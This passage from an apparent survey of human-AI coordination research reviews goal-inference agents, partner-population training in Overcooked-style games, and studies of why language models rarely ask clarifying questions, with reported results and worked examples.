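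The final experiment paired each of 400 people with one of five AI partners. Behavior-AI had trained with a simulated person who ignores the AI, while Belief-AI had trained with one who infers the AI's goal and responds to it. The other three were a self-play agent and two agents trained with varied partners, FCP and MEP. Teams with Belief-AI did best, significantly better than those with Behavior-AI (p < 0.0001), and teams with the self-play agent did worst. The researchers found the same order among self-play, Behavior-AI and Belief-AI when 300 people played a simpler game on a 6-by-6 grid.

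In one layout, Belief-AI moved upwards at the start, which showed that it was going for the star, and 10 of 12 people went for the star too. The self-play agent moved downwards, which could have meant either shape, and only 5 of 13 people matched its goal. In another layout, most of the agents waited until the person had shown a preference, so they didn't need to make their own goals clear, and it made little difference which agent people played with.

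These results are good evidence that an AI should consider how its moves look to its partner, but weaker evidence that the belief model describes how people think. In a separate test, the model's guesses matched people's guesses 57.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than the true answers did (59.4 percent). The model also scored 0.75 on a measure that penalises confident mistakes, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50-50" every time. Belief-AI may succeed mainly because its moves are clear under almost any way of reading them.

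### Recognising a partner's strategy

Two systems from 2026 use an inferred intention to decide how to act. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, start from a weakness of agents trained with many partners, which often learn one compromise strategy for all of them. Their system, TBS, has several specialists and chooses between them during the game:

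1. Ten simulated partners learn to play Overcooked, each with different random bonuses to encourage different habits.
2. An algorithm groups the partners that play well with one another.
3. One specialist trains with each group.
4. Neural networks learn to predict what a partner will do next, such as pick up an onion or deliver a dish. There is one network for each group and one for all groups together.
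5. During a game, TBS finds the group network whose predictions have been closest to those of the general network, and uses that group's specialist. It chooses again at every time step.

Ni and colleagues tested TBS in seven kitchens with ten new simulated partners. When the agents could see everything, TBS matched or beat a single agent that had the same training partners in six of the seven kitchens. When their view was limited, it did so in all seven. In Counter Circuit, its lead grew as the number of training partners rose from 5 to 75.

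It is less clear that knowing the partner's *intentions* makes the difference. TBS normally distinguishes 44 intentions. When Ni and colleagues replaced these with Overcooked's six basic actions, the average score fell only slightly. The system may benefit mostly from recognising a familiar style of play, which is useful but wouldn't let the AI detect when a partner has changed their plan. No people took part, and the new partners had learned to play in the same way as the training partners. A person could play in a style that fits none of the groups.

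### Four hidden goals and a robot arm

In the other system, a language model infers the goal. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot arm built a structure together from nine coloured pieces. They worked from opposite sides, and each had a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their side. The structure had to match both pictures, so the robot could not just follow its own.

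The robot considered four pictures that the person might have, each with a starting probability of 0.25. For each one, the language model predicted what someone with that picture would do and compared this with what the person had done. The robot used these comparisons to update its probabilities, then planned its next move and commented on it if necessary. An ordinary program checked that the move was physically possible.

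Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot, in random order. One version used the full system, and another used the same language model and planner but did not estimate the person's goal. The third used a policy trained by reinforcement learning in self-play. The students' average trust score before the experiment was 68.6.

| Robot | Average steps | Average trust afterwards | Students who finished |
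|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 84.9 | 5 of 5 |
| Language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 81.1 | 5 of 5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 57.1 | 1 of 5 |

The first two rows make a good comparison because only the goal estimate differs. But the difference in results is 1.2 steps among five people, and Mangalindan and colleagues report no significance test. The estimate also had little time to affect the result, since the robot updated it only twice in a typical game. The students could talk to both versions of the robot, which gave it another way to learn about the goal, so the experiment tests whether a separate estimate adds something to conversation.

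The third row compares a reinforcement learning policy with a language-model planner. In simulations, two copies of the policy finished the structure every time, in five steps on average, while two copies of the planner succeeded in only 60 percent of attempts. The ranking reversed with human partners, and four of the five students gave up on the reinforcement learning robot in frustration.

### Misreading people

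All these systems interpret behaviour using a model of how people act, and a bad model can make an AI overconfident. Suppose an AI is 90 percent sure that Ana is going to the left pot, and then she takes a step to the right. If the AI assumes that people step towards their goal 99 percent of the time, its belief in the left pot drops to 8 percent. If it assumes 80 percent, its belief drops only to 69 percent. With the first assumption, the AI would switch to the other pot whenever Ana stepped aside to avoid a spill.

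An AI can also misread people's judgements of its behaviour. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) concerns training from human feedback, in which people compare an agent's possible behaviours. In the paper's example, the agent can take a short path along a cliff or a long, safe one. Someone who doubts that the agent can avoid falling may prefer the long path, even if they would choose the short one for a more capable agent. An AI that assumes they are judging what a perfect agent should do would wrongly conclude that they don't care about speed.

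A model can also overestimate how much people reason about the AI's goal. In Yu and colleagues' simulations, Belief-AI was the best of these three agents when its partner tried to infer its goal, but not when its partner ignored it.

| Game | Simulated partner | Self-play | Behavior-AI | Belief-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 grid | Infers the AI's goal | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 8 × 8 grid | Ignores the AI | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
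| 6 × 6 grid | Infers the AI's goal | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 6 × 6 grid | Ignores the AI | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

On the smaller grid, Belief-AI lost far more with an inattentive partner than it gained with an attentive one. The real participants must have been attentive enough for Belief-AI to gain more than it lost, but someone busy at a stove may not be. Similarly, Stacy and colleagues found that the worst pairs in their signalling study combined a signaller who expected sophisticated reasoning with a receiver who took words literally. An AI can also make the opposite mistake and read too much into a request. If Ana says "red" because her hands are full and she wants the shape at her feet, such an AI will go to the other one.

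### Goals outside the AI's list

Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the goals that the AI considers. Suppose it considers only onion soup and tomato soup, but Ana is cleaning the kitchen. Each of her actions is improbable under both goals, say 0.02 for onion soup and 0.01 for tomato. Only the ratio affects the update, so after five such actions the AI assigns a 97 percent probability to onion soup, even though neither goal explains her behaviour.

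One remedy is to add "something else" to the list and treat it as making all six actions equally likely. If this option starts at 5 percent and the two soups share the rest, two of Ana's cleaning actions raise it to about 85 percent. The AI still couldn't identify what she was doing, but it would have reason to ask. The robot-arm experiment did not test this, because the student's real picture was always among the four that the robot considered.

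A designer can also replace the list with a continuous range of goals. In *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues model a partner's hidden reward as a mixture of ingredients such as safety, cost and greed, and estimate the weight of each. Their agents train in advance on many mixtures, so they can adapt during a task without retraining, even if the partner's reward changes. In the hardest simulated battles, this raised the partners' reward by up to 50 percent. However, the partners were all programs, and the method can't represent a goal that depends on an ingredient the designer didn't think of.

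### Goals that the person is still forming

An assistance game assumes that θ is fixed from the start and that the human knows it, so the robot only has to discover it. But people often start work without knowing exactly what they want. Zhang and colleagues mention that a reward may be undefined even for the people pursuing it, yet their method still assumes that a hidden reward exists and estimates it.

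Ni and colleagues' system has a smaller version of this problem. Its training data labels every moment with the next object the partner handles, on the assumption that nobody changes their mind on the way. If Ana sets out for an onion and then decides to get a dish, the whole walk is labeled as an intention to get the dish, so the system cannot learn to recognize a change of mind from this data.

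A person's wishes can conflict. Someone might ask an AI to drive them to a vegan restaurant, then take the wheel on the way to stop for a doughnut. An AI that assumes consistent preferences would infer that they had wanted the doughnut all along. An AI that foresaw the temptation could take a slightly longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. But it would then be choosing which of the person's wishes to serve, and it couldn't settle that choice by watching them more closely.

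An AI can also accidentally settle a goal that the person hasn't decided on. Suppose Ana starts a house in the building game with two walls and no firm idea of the rest. The assistant infers that she wants a flat roof and builds one. She might have preferred a tower, but the roof is already there and looks fine, so she keeps it. Anyone checking the finished house would conclude that the assistant had guessed her goal correctly, when it had helped to decide it. Counting how many actions the assistant saved her wouldn't reveal the problem either.

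The safest help is work that suits every option still open. If Ana is choosing between onion soup and a mixture of two onions and a tomato, the AI can fetch two onions while she makes up her mind. An assistance game favours this because it earns reward under both objectives. But the game gives the AI only one reason to wait before fetching the third ingredient, which is to learn what Ana has decided. If she hasn't decided, she needs the time more than the AI needs the information, and the game's definition doesn't count giving her that time as a benefit.

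## Training with varied partners and added cooperation rewards

An AI that infers a person's goal needs a designer to decide which goals it should consider and how people act on them. The main alternative leaves this to training. An agent that practises with enough kinds of partner may learn to make room for Ana and fit in with her plans, even though nothing in it represents a joint goal.

### Why self-play agents struggle with people

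The approach grew out of Carroll and colleagues' finding that Overcooked agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a model of a human player. Similar training had already produced programs that beat experts at Go. In a competitive game, a program that plans for the best possible opponent can only gain from the opponent's mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a mistake raises the program's score from 3 to 7. Planning for the best possible partner in a cooperative game is riskier, because the partner's mistakes can lower the program's score. In the paper's cooperative example, the program aims for an outcome worth 8, but the partner's mistake leaves both with 1, the worst result in the game.

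The agents had also picked up rigid habits. In Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and stood waiting for its soup while a person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks circle a central counter, the agents usually acted as if everyone would go the same way round, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

Carroll and colleagues' remedy was to train an agent with an imitation of a human player. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used half to build the imitation. Sixty people then each played with one of three agents. The agent trained with the imitation scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent, and higher than one from a group of agents that had learned together. It was ahead in three of the five kitchens and about level with the better of the other agents in the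 remaining two. Its lead was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people found ways around the other agents' habits.

### Building a population of partners

Recorded games are expensive to collect, so later researchers tried to produce varied partners without them. Most follow the same two stages:

1. Train a population of partners, then freeze them so that they stop learning.
2. Train one new agent, the cooperator, with partners drawn from the population.

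If P is the population and S(π_C, πᵢ) is the task reward that the cooperator π_C earns with partner πᵢ, the second stage looks for the cooperator with the highest average:

J(π_C) = E[S(π_C, πᵢ)], with πᵢ drawn from P

Agents that learn together tend to settle on one way of playing. A frozen partner no longer learns, so the cooperator has to adapt to the partner's habits.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced the version called Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in the random starting values of their neural networks, so that each could settle on its own habits. They saved a copy of each agent before training, at half its final score, and at the end of training. The resulting 96 partners ranged from novices to experts. The table shows average deliveries per game with and without the earlier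 copies.

| Test partner | All three versions | Fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a human player | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Practice with weak partners evidently mattered a great deal, and it required no extra training because the earlier versions already existed. In a study with 114 people, FCP's teams made more deliveries than teams with any of the other agents, including one trained on human data, and people preferred FCP as a partner. FCP used its most-used pot about 56 percent of the time, close to people's 57 percent, while the other agents mostly stuck to one pot, the habit that Carroll and colleagues had noticed.

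FCP leaves the variety of its partners to chance. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward partners for it. Under their method, MEP, each partner in the first stage earns

R(s, a) − α log π̄(a | s)

where π̄ is the average policy of the whole population and α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose that at some point four partners out of five always turn left and one always turns right. With logarithms to base 2, turning right earns a bonus of 2.32α and turning left only 0.32α. A weakness of this bonus is that it depends only on the average. Five partners who each choose at random can earn as much as five with firm but different habits, and only firm habits give the cooperator something to recognise.

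MEP also changes the second stage by ranking the partners by difficulty and drawing the hard ones more often, because an agent that maximises its average score can neglect its most difficult partners. At the simplest setting, if the cooperator currently scores 200, 100 and 20 points with three partners, it plays a sixth, a third and a half of its games with them, respectively.

COLE, from *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), also focuses on difficult partners. A strategy shows *cooperative incompatibility* when it keeps failing with certain partners even as its average score rises. COLE repeatedly looks for such partners, trains a new agent to work with them, and adds that agent to its population.

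*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) goes furthest in seeking varied partners. Its method, CoMeDi, trains partners to do badly with one another, since doing badly together suggests that they follow different conventions. Partners could also meet this goal by sabotaging any game with a stranger, so CoMeDi adds training that discourages sabotage. In a study with 25 people playing in Coordination Ring, only CoMeDi's agent beat the average score that people get with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The usual self-play convention best matched people's behaviour in only about half of the situations where conventions differed.

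An agent can also avoid conventions. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) describes a game in which Alice sees a red or blue card and Bob has to guess its colour. A correct guess earns 5 dollars. Alice can send the number 1 or 2 for free, or pay 1 dollar to show the card. Agents that train together will agree on a code for the numbers. With a stranger, Alice should send a number only if she is more than 80 percent sure that Bob will read it correctly. *Off-belief learning* trains each agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they had been random, so Alice learns to show the card. Meta AI reports that many players of Hanabi, the card game with hints, found the resulting agents more intuitive than earlier ones.

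### Partners who want something else

The partners in FCP and MEP populations differ in habits and skill, but they all try to earn the task reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows a problem with this in a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where customers accept soups of three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are farther away. Every partner in the FCP population learned to cook only onion soup. When FCP's cooperator was paired with a player who preferred tomatoes, it put onions in the player's half-finished tomato soup, which made the soup worthless.

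Their method, *hidden-utility self-play* or HSP, gives some of the partners their own reward:

R_w(s, a₁, a₂) = w · φ(s, a₁, a₂)

Here φ records events such as picking up a tomato or serving a soup, and w gives each event a random weight. A partner with a high weight on tomatoes will cook with them even when onions would be quicker. HSP discards partners that behave too much alike and fills half of its population of 36 with MEP partners. The cooperator then trains with all 36 partners.

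With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, HSP averaged 278 points and the other agents between 16 and 23. Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. The volunteers could first play however they liked, and clearly preferred HSP as a helper. When they played for points in the Distant Tomato kitchen, HSP correctly added 1.41 tomatoes per game to half-filled tomato pots, and the other agents never did. When people chose onions, HSP scored about as well as the others, so it had not simply replaced one fixed preference with another.

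HSP resembles an assistance game, except that the possible goals are represented by the AI's training partners rather than in its beliefs. The designer still has to list the events that a partner might care about. Unlike the robot in an assistance game, the HSP cooperator earns only the task reward. It helps make tomato soup because that is how it earns points with a partner who cooks tomatoes. If Ana wanted to arrange the dishes neatly, training would have given it no reason to help, because neat dishes earn no points.

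### Many kitchens instead of many partners

In 2019 Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work after all if one agent had to learn many kitchens, since it would then need to coordinate in more general ways. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. The paper's agent, CEC, trained only with itself.

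A smaller game suggests why this helps. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and score when they stand on different green squares. A player trained in self-play may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, then fail with a partner that learned the reverse. If the squares and starting positions change every game, that rule no longer works, and the players have to respond to where the squares and the other player are.

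Eighty people played with CEC and several rivals in the Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring kitchen. CEC scored significantly higher than FCP, even though the main rivals had trained in those kitchens and CEC had not. It scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner's moves partly random and learns to predict them. But people rated CEC as more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T, and CEC collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the two results are connected, because an agent that gets out of people's way and goes along with their poor plans may deliver less soup. In 100 new kitchens with unfamiliar AI partners, FCP and E3T scored zero.

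The most recent successor, CECP, varies both partners and kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a game in which two agents must both go to goal A or both go to goal B, and stay there. Like the hunters choosing among equally good prey, they have to agree on a target. CEC agents coped when the goals were in new positions, but when their partners were also new, they earned only about half as much reward as CECP agents. Training in varied surroundings had not stopped the CEC agents from forming conventions about which goal to choose.

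CECP trains six self-play agents across many kitchens, saves early, middle and late versions of each, and trains a cooperator with them, again across many kitchens. The cooperator must also predict what the game will look like one step later. If h is its internal summary of the game so far, a its own action and s′ the next state, it maximises

J − λL, where L = −log p(s′ | h, a)

and λ sets the weight of the predictions. The next state depends partly on the partner's move, so the cooperator cannot predict it well unless h carries some information about the partner.

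In a study with 73 people, CECP scored higher than FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, CEC and PACE in two kitchens it had not been trained on. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. The study did not include E3T, which had outscored CEC, so it is still unclear whether CECP can match E3T. The result also doesn't show that the most varied partners are best, because CoMeDi's partners differed from one another considerably more than CECP's did, by Zhang and colleagues' measure.

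CECP learned to estimate its partner's skill without being instructed to. A simple classifier could predict from h whether the partner was an early, middle or late version, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The cooperator used this information to choose its actions. At one point in Coordination Ring, it puts its onion in the nearest pot if the partner is skilled, apparently relying on the partner to bring another. If the partner is weak, it uses the other pot so that at least one soup gets cooked. But Zhang and colleagues found that h captured broad skill rather than a partner's specific intentions, so CECP may be able to estimate how much Ana will contribute but not which soup she is making.

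Other recent methods concentrate on making simulated partners more realistic or cheaper:

- *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) samples partners from a learned model that a small amount of human data can refine.
- *PopGen* (2026) writes its partners as program code, which adds little to the cost of training.
- *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trains with imperfect partners that avoid certain states of the game. In a study with 40 people, its agents had fewer collisions per delivery and coordinated more smoothly.
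- *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) limits what its partners can perceive and how they can move, based on research on human physiology. They behaved much like real players but varied less, and the study with people is still to come.

That study will also check whether programs rank the same when they play with people as when they play with each other. There is reason to doubt that they will, since CEC had beaten E3T when programs played together.

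### Methods between the two camps

Some reinforcement learning systems include something like a joint goal but let training decide what it means. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation via Unsupervised Learning of Joint Intentions*, want to solve the problem of the climbing game, where neither agent dares to try the best action alone. In one of their examples, agents hunt prey and pay a penalty if only one attacks. An agent could safely attack if it knew that the team's intention was to attack together. Their system works as follows:

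1. The agent that can see the most others becomes a commander, and those it sees become its team. The remaining agents form teams in the same way.
2. The commander's policy picks a code z from a small set.
3. Every team member chooses an action based on z and on what it has observed.

At first the codes mean nothing. Training gives them meaning by increasing the *mutual information* between the code and what happens next:

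I(z; o′ | o) = H(z | o) − H(z | o, o′)

Here o is what the commander sees now, o′ is what it sees at the next step, and H measures uncertainty. Suppose there are two equally likely codes. If code 1 always leads the team to advance and code 2 always leads it to retreat, the next step reveals the code, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If each code leads to its usual action only 80 percent of the time, the mutual information is 0.28 bits. If the team does the same thing under both codes, it is 0.

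Liu and colleagues' agents outperformed other methods in simulated battles, including some in the video game StarCraft. All the players were programs. A person on the team would not receive the code z and could not tell what it meant, so it would not be common ground. The commander also picks a new code at every time step, which makes z closer to a momentary instruction than to a joint commitment.

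A different idea is to find out what people like in a partner and reward agents for it. Biswas and colleagues assumed that exchanging objects is good when they added a reward for constructive interdependence. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, the Hanabi study with 241 people, uses data to identify the qualities people like. The researchers measured how the agents behaved when playing with one another. They then had each participant play four games with each of two agents, and checked which measures predicted people's opinions. The variety of an agent's actions, how often it made plainly good or bad moves, and how well it played with other programs all predicted preferences better than the score the agent and person achieved together.

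The researchers propose using these measures as training rewards, since a computer can calculate them without a person present. They have not yet trained an agent this way, and an agent might learn to score better on the measures without becoming a better partner. An agent that chose its moves at random made one plainly bad move, playing a card it knew would not fit, less often than almost any other agent, probably because it lost its games before it had the chance.

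McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, let people set their partner's behaviour themselves. Their method, Behavior Shaping, adds three personal bonuses to the shared task reward in Overcooked:

r′ = r_task + ω₁ (serves a soup) + ω₂ (puts an onion in a pot) + ω₃ (puts a soup in a dish)

Each expression in brackets is 1 when the agent does that job and 0 otherwise. During training, the agent receives new random weights ω for every game, so a single policy learns to play in many styles. A person can then set each job's weight to "Discourage" (−1), "Neutral" (0) or "Encourage" (1).

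In the first experiment, 59 people compared the Behavior Shaping agent with a self-play agent while the controls were hidden and set to neutral. The Behavior Shaping agent was the better partner. This fits the findings about varied training, since the agent had in effect practised with many versions of itself. In the second experiment, people found their partner more effective and more enjoyable when they could use the controls.

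The controls let Ana assign the AI a role in her plan without waiting for it to infer what she wants. If she encourages it to handle onions and discourages it from serving, it should leave the serving to her. But the settings specify jobs without the goal behind them, so the AI cannot tell when her plan makes the settings obsolete. Ana has to notice this and change them herself, possibly while she is carrying soup.

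### Hunting together without a joint goal

FCP and CECP are good practical evidence that an agent can coordinate with strangers without an explicit joint goal. The collaborative hunting study in *eLife* supports the broader claim that even divided roles can emerge from simple learning. Tsutsui and colleagues had one, two or three simulated predators chase a single prey. Each predator learned separately with its own neural network and treated the others as part of its surroundings.

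When the predators were slower than the prey and two of them shared the reward, one chased the prey while the other took a different route and blocked its escape. The chaser tended to spend time in the same places as the prey (a correlation of 0.65), but the blocker did not (0.01). When only the predator that made the catch earned a reward, both followed the prey (0.83 and 0.78). The networks of the reward-sharing predators seemed to rely on each predator's distance from the prey, and hand-written rules based on distance produced similar hunts.

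If a few rules about distance can produce the blocker's behaviour, explicit intentions aren't needed to explain it, and perhaps aren't needed in the design. An observer might still easily describe the blocker as doing its part in a shared plan.

This argument works for tasks in which the goal is never in question, as was the case here with a single prey. The ten people in the study controlled the prey. The predators caught these unfamiliar opponents more often when there were more predators, which shows that their skills carried over to new prey, but not that they could have hunted alongside a person, let alone one who chose a different target.

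Partner populations have a similar gap. An HSP partner's hidden weights stay the same for the whole game. Yu and colleagues' proof that hidden rewards can represent any human policy covers only people who are consistent and do not adapt to the AI. A cooperator can therefore do well by working out what kind of partner it has and adapting to it. Suppose Ana makes two tomato soups, then switches to onions because a customer asks for them. The agent may have learned that players who start with tomatoes continue with them, because that was true of everyone it trained with.

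A designer could add partners who change goals during a game, and an agent with a memory might learn to follow them, but such changes would have to be common in training. If a change happens in one game out of 50 and ignoring it means losing a 20-point soup, an agent that never learns to notice changes loses an average of only 0.4 points per game. A fair test would use a kitchen like the one in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), where partners can cook two dishes with different ingredients. Partners would switch dishes partway through the game, at times and for reasons that the agent had not encountered in training.

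Teaching an agent to give warnings this way would be harder. A warning earns reward only if the partner responds to it, and a frozen partner that never learned what a warning means will carry on as before. A frozen partner also does not learn from one game to the next that the agent is unreliable, as Ana did when the AI ignored her onions.

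## Language-model partners in conversation and long projects

An agent trained in an Overcooked kitchen can warn Ana only through its movements, but a language model can ask which soup she wants, promise to fetch the onions and tell her if it can't. Whether it does these things at the right moment depends partly on what its developers rewarded during training.

### Why a model guesses when it should ask

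After a language model learns to predict text, its developers usually train it on preferences. People or another model choose the better of two replies to the same message, and the model being trained learns to write more replies like the chosen one. Each comparison covers only one turn of the conversation and doesn't take into account what the user says next.

Suppose Ana types "Write the menu for Friday's dinner". The restaurant is holding two dinners on Friday, a wedding and a staff meal, and the AI assigns equal probability to her meaning either one. Someone comparing a full, attractive menu with the question "Which dinner?" may well prefer the menu, because the comparison ends before Ana answers and the question is useful only after she does.

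In a made-up example, a menu for the right dinner is worth 1 point, each menu Ana has to read subtracts 0.3, and each short message subtracts 0.05.

| What the AI does | Value of the next reply alone | Value of the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a menu for one of the dinners | 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.525 |
| Asks which dinner | −0.05 | 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.3 = 0.6 |

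If the AI guesses wrong, Ana has to correct it and read a second menu, so that conversation is worth 1 − 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.3 = 0.35. Guessing scores higher on the next reply, but asking scores higher over the whole conversation unless the AI is more than about 71 percent sure which dinner she means. An assistance game would also favour asking, since it counts reward until the end of the game.

People make small checks like this all the time. Researchers call them *grounding acts* because they build common ground. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted three: asking what someone meant, asking a follow-up question, and acknowledging what they said. They took 300 written conversations from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. At each of the expert's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write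 the next message. On average, its messages were 77.5 percent less likely to contain a grounding act than the experts' own. In the emotional support conversations, GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but Shaikh and colleagues also looked for a cause by training an open model, Mistral 7B, and testing it at ten points during training. The longer the model trained on preferences, the less its grounding acts coincided with people's (correlations between −0.70 and −0.89). The preference data also discouraged questions, which appeared in 18.4 percent of the rejected replies and 13.8 percent of the preferred ones.

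Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions only partly helped. Follow-up questions rose from 11 to 42 percent of its emotional support messages, above people's 28 percent. Their timing improved somewhat, but its requests for clarification matched people's slightly less often than they would have by chance.

### What happens in real conversations

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of people using OpenAI's models and Microsoft's Bing Chat, using a language model to label each message. Users asked for clarification in 6 percent of their turns and the assistants in 2 percent. Users also asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the assistants did. In 45 percent of their turns, the assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for. Unlike GPT-3.5 in the earlier study, they also acknowledged requests very often, which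 may have given users a false sense of being understood.

The clarification figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare assistants with the people they were serving. When a person played the assistant in a separate set of conversations, they also asked for clarification in just 2 percent of turns. Corrections are stronger evidence, though the tasks were not the same. Users corrected a misunderstanding ("I meant JavaScript, not Python") in 18 percent of their turns with a language model, compared with 3 percent when a person played the assistant.

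Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In the logs of OpenAI's models, 12 percent of conversations began with a user trying to fix a misunderstanding, often one left over from an earlier session. After a turn like that, the user's next turn was another attempt to fix a misunderstanding 30 percent of the time. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, or some requests may be difficult throughout.

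Shaikh and colleagues turned the logs into RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening requests. Depending on the request, the model should ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or just answer. Models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, averaged 23 percent accuracy, below the 33 percent expected by chance. They responded correctly to 96 percent of the requests that needed only an answer, but to 2 percent of the rest.

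A small Llama model reached 54 percent on RIFTS when a forecasting program flagged which requests needed a question in reply. But a similar program had selected the requests for the test, so part of this gain may come from the similarity between the two programs. Some of the expected responses are also debatable. For example, RIFTS requires a question in reply to "What causes tailbone pain?", but many people who type that would rather have an answer.

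### Training on the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, changed what the training rewards. Their method scores a reply by the conversation it leads to:

1. The model writes several possible replies to the conversation so far.
2. For each reply, a second language model plays the user, who has a goal that the assistant cannot see. The two continue the conversation for a few turns.
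3. A scoring function rates each conversation as a whole.
4. The average rating of the conversations that follow a reply becomes that reply's reward.
5. The model trains to prefer replies with higher rewards.

If t is a conversation and g is the user's goal, the rating is

R(t, g) = match(t, g) − min(λ × length(t), 1) + judge(t)

The first term compares the finished document, program or answer with a reference solution. The second charges for the text that the user has to read and write, with λ setting the price. The third is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was. The *multiturn-aware reward* of a reply m is then

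MR(m) = E[R(conversation so far + m + continuation, g)]

where the average runs over the simulated continuations.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply is a complete program that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user never requested. The other reply is to ask which word splitter to use and how to handle errors. A language model judging helpfulness rated the program as more helpful. When the conversation was simulated for two or three more turns, the questions received a much higher reward because the answers led to code that worked.

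Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in this way. Using simulated users, they compared it with the same model given only an instruction to ask questions.

| Task | Measure of the result | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM | Interactivity, instructed | Interactivity, CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing documents | Similarity to the target text | 35.0 | 36.8 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
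| Writing code | Programs that pass | 11.0% | 13.0% | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Solving maths problems | Correct answers | 12.5% | 16.5% | 46.0 | 60.0 |

The largest gains were in interactivity, which the training rewarded directly, while the finished work improved by only a few points. Simulating the rest of the conversation still seems to help. In the document task, models trained for the same qualities in the immediate reply did worse than models trained for them in the simulated conversations that followed.

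The 201 participants in the human study wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with CollabLLM, the original model, or the same model instructed to ask questions. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent. People spent 10.4 percent less time with it than with the original model and 15.6 percent less than with the instructed model. One user said of the original model, "The AI just agreed with me on pretty much everything." Another complained that the instructed model kept asking the same questions. One CollabLLM user also had to repeat information they had already given.

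Everyone in the study had to take at least eight turns, even if they would have been happy with the first draft. This minimum suits an assistant trained for long conversations.

A separate test measured how well CollabLLM judged when to ask a question. CollabLLM asked one in response to 53 percent of ambiguous requests, compared with 15 percent for GPT-4o. But it answered only 72 percent of clear requests directly, compared with 96 percent for GPT-4o. Much of what it had learned was to ask more often, and it improved less at telling when a question was needed.

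The simulated users also know what they want from the start, and the reference solution never changes. If Ana is still deciding what kind of dinner to hold, the right question may be one that helps her decide. According to *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), *DiscoverLLM* (2026) trains models for this case by rewarding them for helping people turn vague preferences into definite intentions.

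### Keeping notes on a partner

CollabLLM learns when to ask without keeping any separate record of what its partner thinks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, built an agent that does keep one. It plays an Overcooked-style game in which two cooks make burgers in a ring-shaped kitchen, and it divides its work among three modules:

- The theory-of-mind module reads the history of the game every 75 time steps and writes up to 100 words about the person's habits and plans, and how the agent should adapt.
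- The policy module chooses what to do. Hand-written rules handle routine decisions quickly, and a language model adjusts them using the notes. A simple program turns a choice such as "prepare beef" into movements.
- The communication module decides whether to send the person a message of up to ten words.

The notes are ordinary text. One example records that the person seems to finish the most urgent orders first and does not always follow the agent's suggestions. GPT-4o mini rewrites its notes after reading what has happened since the last version. Unlike a Bayesian model, the module doesn't assign probabilities to possible goals.

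Zhang and colleagues analysed data from 68 people, who each played three games with the full agent and three with a version that had no theory-of-mind module. The participants knew there were two agents, but not how they differed. The researchers also split the participants into groups that differed in who could send messages. The table gives the average of people's best scores.

| Who could send messages | Without the module | With the module |
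|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

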